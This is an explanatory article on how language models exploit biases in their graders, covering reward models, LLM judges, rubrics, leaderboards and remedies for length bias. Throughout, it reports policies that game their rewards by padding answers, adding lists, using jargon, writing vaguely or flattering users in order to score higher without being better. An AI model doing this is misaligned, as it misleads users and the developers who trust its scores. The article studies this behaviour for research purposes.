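# Length, flattery and formatting: how language models exploit the biases of their graders

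## What grades a language model, and how can a grader be exploited?

A grader is a person, or a model standing in for a person, that scores or compares a language model's answers. Developers use graders to train and rank chatbots. Many graders have a bias, meaning that they give higher marks to answers with a certain feature even when those answers are no better. Length is the best-known such feature; others are bullet points, a confident tone and agreement with the user. A model trained to score well with a biased grader tends to produce more of the feature, which raises its score without improving its answers.

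Developers need graders because most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) asks which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. Nobody can look up the answer as they could the name of a president. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but for poems, advice and explanations, developers have to get judgements of quality from another source and turn them into a training signal.

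### The kinds of grader

The earliest graders were human raters. Researchers used people's preferences to train systems for control problems, and later to train language models to summarise texts and follow instructions. A rater typically reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. This is slow and expensive. Lambert puts the price of one human comparison in 2026 at about $1 or more, and reinforcement learning can use thousands or even millions of batches of new answers.

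Reward models got round the problem of volume. A reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the score. It learns from a stock of human comparisons through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A gap of 0 between the scores of answers A and B means even odds. A gap of 1 in A's favor gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or a 73% chance that a rater picks A, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. It is 0.31 if the chosen answer was ahead by one point and 1.31 if it was behind by one. Training adjusts the scores to reduce this loss. The formula doesn't include the rater's reason for choosing. A rater who picked A for its accuracy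 and a rater who picked A for its tidy layout produce the same data point, so a reward model can end up scoring answers higher for their layout.

From 2023, developers also prompted general language models to do the rater's job directly. Such an LLM judge needs no training on comparisons. Lambert reproduces the prompt for MT-Bench, an early chat benchmark, in which the model is told to compare two answers, explain itself briefly and output A, B or a tie. The prompt also includes the line "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation", along with similar warnings about the order of the answers and the names of the assistants. An AI label costs less than a cent, but Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI data has less noise and more bias than human data. This matters for training because noise tends to average out over many comparisons, while bias does not.

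Rubric verifiers, which spread in late 2024 and 2025, are LLM judges that mark an answer against a written list of criteria. The weighted sum of the marks is the reward. One rubric in Lambert's book is for a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. Some of its ten criteria are close to checkable (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period). Others, such as "engaging language", are as subjective as any rater's opinion. *Rubricon* (2026) trains Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 1,204 prompts from the medical benchmark HealthBench, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite checks each answer against a rubric. The same Gemini model also marks the final test on 500 other prompts, using rubrics that experts wrote. Using the same grader keeps the comparison consistent, but if Gemini marks criteria as met too readily, it will inflate both the training reward and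 the test score.

The most recent kind of grader is the reasoning judge, a model that reasons at length before it scores. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) presents it as a way to use more computation for supervision where nobody can check an answer directly.

None of these graders has displaced the earlier ones. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) still compares its new grader with prompted LLM judges, reward models that output only a score, and "generative" reward models that write out a judgement before choosing. It also tunes one small model on preferences from several of these sources. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), technical reports on the Chinese models Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 describe rubric-like criteria in their training or data pipelines, though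 the documentation is often partial. Lambert judges that cheaper labels have clearly not replaced human raters, and that much of the industry regards human data as a competitive advantage.

### How training magnifies a small bias

Researchers call the model under training the policy. The simplest way to optimise a policy against a score is best-of-N, in which the policy writes N answers to a prompt, the grader scores each one, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring answer. This does not change the policy's weights.

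Reinforcement learning changes the weights. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular method from DeepSeek, the policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive results more likely and answers with negative results less likely.

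Unchecked, this can end in text that scores well and reads as nonsense, so most set-ups subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

objective = average score − β × drift

The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence. It is zero when the trained policy gives every answer the same probability as the starting model did, and it grows quickly when the policy favours answers the starting model would rarely write. The number β sets the size of the penalty for drift.

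Suppose a grader judges quality well, except that it adds 0.2 points for a bulleted list. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this raises an answer's chance of beating an equally good one from 50% to 55%, which few people would notice in a test. Suppose also that the starting model uses a list in 20% of its answers, and that its answers to some prompt are otherwise equally good. Best-of-16 then picks an answer with a list whenever at least one of the sixteen has one, so lists appear in 97% of the selected answers, up from 20%.

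Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty has a similar effect. Under the objective above, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales, a known result given in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). With β at 0.1, the extra 0.2 points multiply the odds of a list by about 7.4, raising lists from 20% of answers to 65%. The paper's experiment used a β of 0.02, at which the same bonus would multiply the odds by about 22,000 if training reached the optimum.

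GRPO's arithmetic adds a twist. In a group of four equally good answers of which one has a list, that answer ends up about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, and it would do so if the bonus were 0.02 points instead of 0.2. Dividing by the standard deviation erases the information that the bias was small. (Some later variants drop the division for related reasons.)

When answers differ a lot in quality, a bonus of 0.2 will rarely decide which one scores higher. But adding bullet points is easier than improving quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), points out that surface features are easier to generate than better reasoning, so optimisation shifts towards them. It adds that strong optimisation also pushes the policy towards kinds of answer that were scarce in the grader's training data, where the grader's scores are least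 reliable. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

When the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls, the outcome is usually called reward hacking. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained proxy reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the drift, then stalled or declined past a certain point. Larger policies over-optimised about as much as small ones. The drift penalty raised the proxy score at a given amount of drift but did not measurably improve the gold score. Lambert, however, writes that a higher penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given drift. On the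 2022 evidence, the penalty seems to act more like early stopping than a fix for the grader.

Collecting more human comparisons would probably improve the proxy only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version of the experiment, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and took N in best-of-N as high as 8,192. (The standard formula for the drift of best-of-N, log N − (N−1)/N, gives 1.8 for best-of-16 and 8.0 for best-of-8,192.) The highest gold score that a policy reached grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises by only about 40% over that 500-fold increase in data. Their theory implies that the drift developers allow should grow only as fast as the logarithm of the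 number of comparisons.

Both experiments use a reward model as the "truth". They therefore measure how far two graders diverge as a policy is optimized against one of them, and they can't detect a bias that the gold model shares with its proxy. The same basic pattern appears with LLM judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* found that policies trained against ordinary judges kept earning higher rewards from the judge used in training, while their scores from a gold-standard judge eventually began to fall.

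### A bias in the grader, an exploit by the policy

The 0.2-point bonus for lists is a bias even if nobody trains a model against that grader. It becomes an exploit when a policy uses it to gain score without gaining quality. To find a bias, one varies the feature in the answer and checks whether the score changes. Finding an exploit requires comparing the policy before and after optimisation, and also showing that quality did not rise along with the feature, since a trained model's longer answers may just be more complete. A bias can also go unused, as when the starting model never writes a list and best-of-16 therefore has none to select.

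Some graders work outside the training loop and rank finished models for leaderboards. The best-known public example is Arena, formerly LMArena, where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula, which can include extra features to adjust for style. In principle such a grader only measures models, but LMArena has told its users that their preferences have changed how models are trained and which ones get released. A developer who tries several versions of a model on voters and releases the winner is running best-of-N on whole models instead of answers, which magnifies the voters' biases in the same way.

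Another reason a bias can pass a test and still do damage in training is that developers usually test a grader on a fixed set of answers, which can look quite different from the answers a policy writes after optimisation against that grader. Lamparth and colleagues call the first set the audit distribution and the second the policy-induced distribution. For example, a grader that favours compliments will do well on a test set in which almost no answer opens by complimenting the user. A policy trained against that grader may then open every answer with a compliment, and the test result, though correct, does not apply to those answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove a stronger result about whether such tests can show that a remedy worked.

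### Why rewritten pairs beat correlations

If longer answers win 60% of the comparisons in a collection, the grader may be biased towards length, or it may be rewarding only content. Thorough answers are longer, and a stronger model may write answers that are both longer and more accurate. The same ambiguity affects any feature that is correlated with quality or with another feature.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) constructs its own pairs of answers to test graders. A language model rewrites an existing answer to strengthen one feature, for instance by turning prose into a list. It then rewrites the result to produce a new plain version, and the grader compares the two rewrites. Both answers are rewrites because a model leaves its own habits in the text it rewrites, and if only one had been rewritten, the grader might be responding to those habits.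 In one example about exercise, the plain version names benefits for heart health, bones and mood in a sentence, and the other gives the same three benefits as a numbered list. If a grader systematically scores the list higher, differences in content probably aren't the reason.

The team summarises the results with two numbers. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the grader favours the version with more of the feature. The miscalibration rate is the share in which the grader disagrees with the majority of three human raters, on a sample of 100 pairs for each feature. The team includes human votes because a high skew rate can be reasonable, for example if people also find a list easier to use.

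Rewriting a text to change one feature can change others too. In the length example, the longer text on exercise adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a remark on the hormone cortisol, so a grader that favours it may be crediting the extra information. The human benchmark is also limited, because a bias that human raters share with a reward model will not count as miscalibration. Rewritten pairs can establish that a grader has a bias, but whether a policy will exploit it depends on what the policy writes once training has begun.

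## Why do graders reward surface features at all?

Human raters slightly favour certain surface features, and the graders that learn from them favour those features more strongly. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model relabelled two collections of human votes using a single rule: prefer the longer answer. The new labels matched 57.1% of the votes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) and 57.7% of those from PRISM, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

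Raters probably reward surface features because checking an answer is hard. An answer with eight claims takes time to verify, while its length is visible at once, and Wang and colleagues suggest that raters take length as a sign of thoroughness. Preferences also vary between groups of raters. A rule that favors neutral answers over informative ones matches 58.0% of PRISM's labels on the pairs where it applies, but only 40.8% of Chatbot Arena's. A reward model trained on one group's labels can therefore learn a preference that the other group doesn't share.

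### How a lean becomes a score

The step from votes to scores has a fairly exact description. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work it out for answers that agree with a user's false belief, but the algebra holds for any feature that an answer either has or lacks. A reward model can learn to score the feature only from mixed pairs, in which one answer has it and the other does not. For each mixed pair, let p be the probability that raters choose the answer with the feature, and convert it to log-odds:

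log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly and data are unlimited, the reward model's average bonus for the feature equals the average of these log-odds. When p is 55% in every mixed pair, the bonus is 0.2 points, the same as the imaginary bonus for bulleted lists.

Even when raters usually prefer answers with a feature, the reward model may not give that feature a bonus. Suppose answers with the feature win 60% of the time against nine-tenths of the answers without it, but only 1% of the time against the remaining tenth, which are far better. Raters then choose the feature in 54% of mixed pairs, yet the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model scores the feature slightly lower. Because lopsided preferences affect this average more than narrow ones, the raw percentages that most studies report are only a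 rough guide to what a reward model will learn.

Shapira and colleagues also checked whether the direction of the bonus predicts what optimisation does. They sorted prompts by whether a reward model scored agreement above correction, then applied best-of-N. Agreement rose with N on prompts where the reward model favoured it and fell on the others. This supports their view that optimisation amplifies a bias already in the reward and does not create one. (Their theory allows an exception under strong optimisation, where a few answers with extreme scores can reverse the direction.)

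In this idealised account, the reward model is exactly as biased as its raters. Real reward models are often more biased, and the reasons are less settled. Wang and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that combining many human values into one number favours "survivor features", traits such as length that are easier to represent in a single score than traits such as conciseness.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) combined several reward models into ensembles so that their individual errors might cancel. The ensembles resisted reward hacking better than single reward models, but they failed where all the members made similar errors. Summarisers still wrote too much when rewarded for summary quality and too little when rewarded for factuality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. An error that every member makes is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, which points to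 the data the members share.

### Five features, one at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined both the training data and the graders' choices for five features of model-written text: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used 100 questions for each feature. For length, structure and jargon, they took single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and for vagueness they used questions about research on language processing. GPT-4o wrote the answers and rewrote each one, both with the feature strengthened and in a plain version.

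Seven graders then chose between the two rewrites. Four were reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork collection of comparisons. The other three were the LLM judges Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were strong models in early 2025 but have since been overtaken.

The skew rate and the miscalibration rate have simple formulas. Let Δs be the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the plain version, and let 1[…] equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Over N pairs:

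skew rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[Δs > 0]

miscalibration rate = (1/N) × Σ | 1[Δs > 0] − 1[most raters chose the feature] |

For an LLM judge, its pick replaces the sign of Δs. A grader can have the same skew rate as the raters and still disagree with them on most pairs. For example, if the grader and the raters each choose the list in 60 of 100 pairs, they could disagree on as many as 80.

Averaged over the five features, the reward models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of pairs, while random guessing would do so in 50%. The team also measured how the difference in each feature between two answers correlated with the choice between them. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. So people mildly avoided these features when little else differed, while the reward model moderately favoured them.

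Graders probably learn to reward surface features from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons, when only one of the two answers was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. If those odds held for every pair in which only one answer had the feature, the reward model would learn to add about 0.64 points for structure and 0.18 for jargon.

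This evidence is only suggestive, because the team describes the Skywork labels as human choices but the collection mixes several data sets. According to *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), one of them, OffsetBias, pairs good answers with generated ones that look attractive but contain serious errors. Training on such pairs should weaken a reward model's preference for attractive-looking answers, so the lean towards structure exists despite them. Their inclusion also means that the 65.5% figure is not a clean measure of what people like.

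A comparison by Zhou and colleagues suggests more strongly that the training data is responsible. Their benchmark covers twelve biases. For stylistic features, a model rewrites a pair of answers so that the worse one gains the feature and the better one loses it. The benchmark then measures the share of a grader's originally correct judgements that flip. The average was 20.6% for a Skywork reward model of the generation that Bharadwaj's team tested. It was 11.4% for the model's successor, which was built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model but trained on more and better-filtered comparisons. The two versions may differ in other ways, but better data seems to have cut the flip rate by almost half without a redesign of the grader.

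### Jargon and vagueness

Jargon and vagueness get less attention than length and flattery, but the reward models were most miscalibrated on them. Miscalibration was above 50% for both features, so random guessing would have matched people's choices at least as well.

In the jargon pairs, a remark that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight becomes a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". People chose the technical version in only 20.9% of pairs, while the reward models chose it in 47.5%. The models therefore showed almost no preference between jargon and plain language, whereas people clearly disliked the jargon.

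That fits the training data, where jargon had a small advantage. Technical terms there often come with real expertise, and I guess they usually do in answers to technical questions. Raters may have been rewarding that expertise.

In the rewritten pairs, the answer gains technical terms but no knowledge, so the effects of the two can be separated. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters also notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two answers.

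Vagueness here means making many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. In one example, the question is how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions. The specific answer discusses transformer models and training on ambiguous dialogues. The vague answer has a phrase or two under each of several headings, including "Data Utilization", "Technological Approaches" and "Ongoing Challenges". People preferred the specific answer, but the reward model scored the vague one higher. Across all the vagueness pairs, the reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time, and the LLM judges' choices also differed strongly from people's. The team attributes this to broad statements being hard to prove wrong, which leaves raters less to penalise.

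The vagueness result deserves more caution than the jargon result. The questions needed specialist knowledge, so three of the paper's authors rated the answers themselves, knowing what the study was about. In the published example, the vague answer is also a list of headed points while the specific one is prose, so a preference for lists could explain part of the result. Some of the disagreement may also be what Zhou and colleagues class as error rather than bias, where a grader lacks the knowledge to tell which answer is better. A small reward model, for example, may be unable to judge a summary of research on language processing.

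Their benchmark also contains what looks like the opposite bias, "concreteness", a preference for answers with specific details, figures and complex terms. Adding these to the worse answer flipped 18.3% of the correct judgements of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, one of the four that Bharadwaj's team tested. The figure was 1.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 75.1% for Auto-J-13B, an older model fine-tuned for judging. The same reward model can thus favour both empty overviews and needless precision, perhaps because broad coverage and detail both make an answer look knowledgeable.

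### Are some of these preferences legitimate?

Graders should arguably give surface features some weight, because lists are easier to scan, specialists want technical terms, and longer answers often contain more information.

The human votes support this defence for structure, where people liked the lists nearly as much as the reward models did and miscalibration was lowest. They count against it for jargon and for length, where people usually preferred the shorter rewrite. The average correlation of −0.12 obscures these differences between features. Sycophancy complicates both sides of the argument. The reward models favoured it about as often as people did, but if people like hearing that they are right, matching them only reproduces their bias.

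The votes don't show what every reader would prefer. Crowd workers in the United States and Britain rated the jargon pairs, answering for a general audience. The technical rewrites were supposed to suit "a technically proficient audience", but no such audience took part, and a cardiologist, for example, might well have chosen differently.

### Why no data set can mark length as spurious

*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) defines spurious correlations as features that are "useful in the training data but unreliable in general". *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses two probabilities to distinguish two different cases that fit this definition. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce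 the label.

A director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency, because replacing "Spielberg" does not change whether the review is positive. The word "not" has high necessity, because removing it often reverses a sentence's meaning, but its sufficiency is low, because its presence alone does not make a review negative. A model should ignore the director's name, but it has to use "not" together with the words around it.

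Length, like the word "not", is what Lamparth and colleagues call a partially informative feature. Cutting a good set of instructions to one line usually ruins it, but padding a bad set does not make it good. They cite evidence that reward scores rise with length when the extra words carry information, and that the rise flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens (word fragments), as expected if later words add less information.

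Joshi and colleagues tested two standard remedies on sentence classification. Balancing the data so that a feature no longer predicts the label works well for irrelevant features, but when the feature is necessary, the model is still not equally accurate on examples with and without the feature. Deleting a necessary feature from the model's internal representation significantly hurts performance. Work that Lamparth's team cites found a similar problem in reward models. Two methods of suppressing the influence of length made scores depend less on it but also lowered accuracy, and they more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer.

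More comparisons of the same kind would not reveal how much of the preference for length is legitimate. If the complete answers in a data set are always the longer ones, a reward function that rewards completeness and one that rewards length can both fit every choice in it. Their rankings differ only when long answers have little content, and a policy may start to write such answers.

Length is a spurious feature only if true quality stays the same when length varies and everything else is fixed. This is hard to test because nobody observes true quality directly, and length rarely varies alone, since extra words add either content or padding. Counts of bullet points or exclamation marks are also limited by length, because a very short answer has no room for many of them.

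### Training on flipped pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair their reward models by fine-tuning them on comparisons in which the answer with the surface feature loses. They took Skywork pairs where neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o write it into the rejected answer, and kept the original winner. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature, and for structure and jargon they also mixed in 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

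Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Nearly all of the clear improvement was in the two lesser-known features: miscalibration fell by 17.0 points for jargon (95% interval 2.9 to 31.1) and by 22.7 for vagueness (9.4 to 36.0). The small drop for length and the slight rises for structure and sycophancy were within the margin of error.

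The team attributes those two rises to overcorrection, since the reward models had already favoured lists no more often than people did, and flattery less often. The method encourages overcorrection because every new pair attaches the feature to the losing answer. With no new examples in which a list belongs to the better answer, the training can teach the reward model to penalise a feature that is partially informative about quality.

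Even with jargon, the training succeeded only partly. Afterwards, the reward models chose the technical version in about 22% of pairs, almost exactly the human rate of 20.9%, but they still disagreed with people on about a third of the pairs or more. Two judges choosing jargon independently at those rates would disagree on 34%. Some of the disagreement is noise in the human votes, but the reward models seem to have learned how often people choose jargon without learning in which cases they choose it.

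The repair barely changed average scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models on fixed comparisons, which suggests it did little harm elsewhere. The team did not train a policy against the repaired reward models.

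## Do graders still prefer longer answers?

OpenAI knew about the length bias when it released ChatGPT. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) listed as a limitation that the model was "often excessively verbose", partly because of over-optimisation and partly because "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". OpenAI built its reward models from these trainers' rankings of answers, so their preference became part of the reward.

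### How much of the early gain was length?

The post gave no figures, but Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from length in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). Using Llama models with 7 billion parameters, they trained a reward model on each of three sets of comparisons, then optimised a policy against it with PPO, a reinforcement learning method older than GRPO. In the first set, WebGPT, people had compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, upvotes decided which of two answers to a technical question was better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies, with prompts designed to make one of them worse.

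During training, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD, and rewards rose too. To measure how much of the reward gain came from length alone, the team sorted answers by length into 20-token groups and compared rewards before and after training within each group. If a trained model's answers score no better than the starting model's answers of the same length, its reward rose only because it wrote longer answers. Improvement within groups accounted for 2.0% of the reward gain on WebGPT, 27.2% on RLCD and 53.4% on Stack. The Stack figure is probably higher because answers there were already near the length limit and couldn't grow much.

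The 2.0% is a rough estimate. On WebGPT, few answers after training were as short as those before it, so few length groups contained both. With a stronger drift penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15.1%. The method also counts the effects of anything that comes with length, including extra information, as effects of length.

In a second experiment, the team replaced the reward model with a formula that uses nothing but length:

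reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The target length for WebGPT was 156 tokens. An answer of exactly that length earns 1, and answers of 117 or 195 tokens earn 0.75. Policies trained on this formula, which scores only length, beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on the real reward models, each of which had learned from between 20,000 and 100,000 comparisons. The win rates were 56% for the formula and 58% for the reward model on WebGPT, 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD.

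Simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models decided these contests, and they may have favoured long answers too, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text than the formula did (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect the drift penalty made the difference. The starting model would rarely write repetitive padding, so a policy that must write longer answers without drifting far from that model may become more descriptive instead.

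"A Long Way to Go" traced the bias mainly to the reward models. Within a batch of answers, reward correlated with length at 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD, although longer answers were preferred only slightly more often in the training data. The researchers then balanced the data so that longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT this reduced the correlation to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On RLCD the correlation fell only to 0.62. Penalising length during training often stopped the reward from rising.

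LLM judges in 2023 differed widely in how often they preferred padded answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested three judges on 23 answers that contained a numbered list. The researchers made a longer version of each answer with a "repetitive list", and a judge failed if it rated the longer version as better. Two of the judges failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). All three called a tie between identical answers, so the failures weren't random noise.

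### Taking length out of a leaderboard

GPT-4 resisted repeated lists, but a leaderboard that used a later version of it as the judge was still vulnerable to longer answers. The leaderboard, AlpacaEval, gives a chatbot 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot's score is its average win rate. A model compared with itself should score 50%, and GPT-4 Turbo did. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that its score rose to 64.3% when the prompt asked for "as much detail as possible" and fell to 22.9% when the prompt asked it to be concise.

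Their remedy leaves the judge alone and corrects the score afterwards. It asks what the win rate would have been if the chatbot's answers had been as long as the baseline's. To estimate this, they fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(chatbot wins) = sigmoid(model term + φ × tanh(d / s) + instruction term)

The model term measures how good the chatbot is compared with the baseline. The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. In the length term, d is the difference in length between the two answers and s is the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function levels off, giving 0.76 for a difference of one standard deviation, 0.96 for two, and never more than 1. The number φ, estimated separately for each chatbot, is the strength of the length effect. After fitting the regression, the team sets the length term to zero and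 averages the predicted chances over all 805 instructions.

Suppose a chatbot is somewhat weaker than the baseline, so that the model and instruction terms add up to −0.5 for one instruction. Its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and φ is 1. The length term raises the sum to 0.26, which gives a predicted 57% chance of a win. Setting that term to zero returns the sum to −0.5 and lowers the chance to 38%. Without this correction, the judge's verdicts would make the weaker chatbot look better than the baseline. Doubling the extra length would raise the uncorrected chance only to 61%.

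The correction made it much harder to gain by asking for longer answers:

| Model | Ordinary win rate, concise to verbose prompt | Length-controlled win rate, concise to verbose prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |

After the regression, Mixtral scored almost the same with the concise and verbose prompts, while Claude 2.1 still scored 12 points higher with the verbose one. Some of that gain may be bias that the regression missed, but some may be deserved, since a model told to be brief can leave out things that readers want.

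The ranking changed too. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about two-thirds as long as the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. A GPT-4 version from June 2023 rose 20 places. The models that fell most were open models trained on human feedback, which fits the suspicion that their developers had, knowingly or not, optimised for a judge that favoured longer answers.

A developer could game a correction like this by cutting short the model's answers to instructions it handles badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to the answers' shortness and adjust the model's score upward. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues added a weak penalty that keeps φ small, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first.

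Dubois and colleagues argue that the new scores are better because the scores' rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The difference is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07). Arena's voters may also like long answers, as the team acknowledges, and Arena now has a length coefficient of its own, so agreement with Arena can't show that the bias is gone. The regression also removes all credit for length, whether the extra words were padding or useful detail. Because the judge is unchanged, a developer who uses it as a training reward still gets the original bias.

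### Reward models that prefer a short wrong answer

Developers of reward models tried to fix the grader itself by curating its training data, and in some cases they overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four newer reward models that rank near the top of public leaderboards and an older one, based on the language model DeBERTa, that the OpenAssistant project published in 2023.

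Fein and colleagues used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, because a solution can be short or long and still be correct. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the team kept one correct and one wrong solution, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model then rewrote the correct solution more verbosely, averaging 477 words, and the reward models scored all three. By the team's standard, a grader may take length into account, but padding a correct answer should not make it prefer a wrong one.

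The table gives the share of problems on which each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one. The last column gives that share after the team's correction.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
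| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

When the solutions were of similar length, the DeBERTa model failed to separate correct ones from wrong ones. Its 83.7% score on verbose solutions came entirely from length bias, which favoured the correct solutions because the team had padded only those. The four newer models are much better at mathematics, but all did worse when the correct solution was long. The AllenAI model preferred the wrong solution in 19% of cases when the correct one was concise and in 44% when it was verbose.

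Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. That would be overcorrection, like the slight rises in miscalibration that Bharadwaj and colleagues saw after training on flipped pairs. The quality of the padding may also have contributed. A small model wrote it, and a reward model may have given lower scores because the explanations were muddled rather than because they were long.

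The reversal also doesn't appear everywhere. On RewardBench 2, a general test set, all four newer models still gave higher scores to longer answers, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. This doesn't contradict the mathematics result, because in a mixed set of real answers the longer ones may be better on average. When the team had a small Llama model write 64 solutions to each of a set of GSM8K problems, without padding them on purpose, the newer models' scores barely correlated with length (between −0.02 and +0.03). The penalty may therefore matter little until a policy begins to write much longer explanations than a grader's developers expected.

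### Removing a direction from the reward model

The correction in the last column of the table needs no retraining. As a reward model reads an answer, it turns the text into a long list of numbers called activations, and its final layer converts the last of these lists, h, into the score. Fein and colleagues collected h for many verbose correct solutions and many concise ones. They averaged each set, subtracted the concise average from the verbose one, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p, along which verbose answers differ from concise ones. Before the final layer computes the score, they remove the part of h that lies along p:

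h′ = h − (p · h) p

Here p · h is the distance that h extends in the direction p. Two answers whose activations differ only along p have the same h′ and therefore the same score.

The method works for both kinds of bias because it removes the direction's effect whether that effect is positive or negative. Suppose that padding moves an answer 3 units along p, and that the final layer is a weighted sum. Padding raises the score by 6 points if the layer adds 2 points per unit, and lowers it by 6 if the layer subtracts 2 per unit. After the projection, padding doesn't change the score in either case. The DeBERTa model lost its preference for verbose solutions, which left its accuracy close to chance, and the AllenAI model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost. For the Skywork model based on Llama, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

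The side effects were modest. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the largest drop among the newer models was 1.9 points. In most of the models, one direction seems to hold nearly all the information about length. A simple classifier could separate verbose from concise solutions almost perfectly using the AllenAI model's activations, but did no better than chance once the team removed that direction. In the smallest Skywork model (0.6 billion parameters), the classifier still worked fairly well after the removal, so this model must represent length in more than one way.

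Fein and colleagues also tried best-of-64 on open-ended instructions from AlpacaEval, with a new direction built from the longest and shortest answers to other prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the selected solutions rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from the DeBERTa model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the newer models hardly changed.

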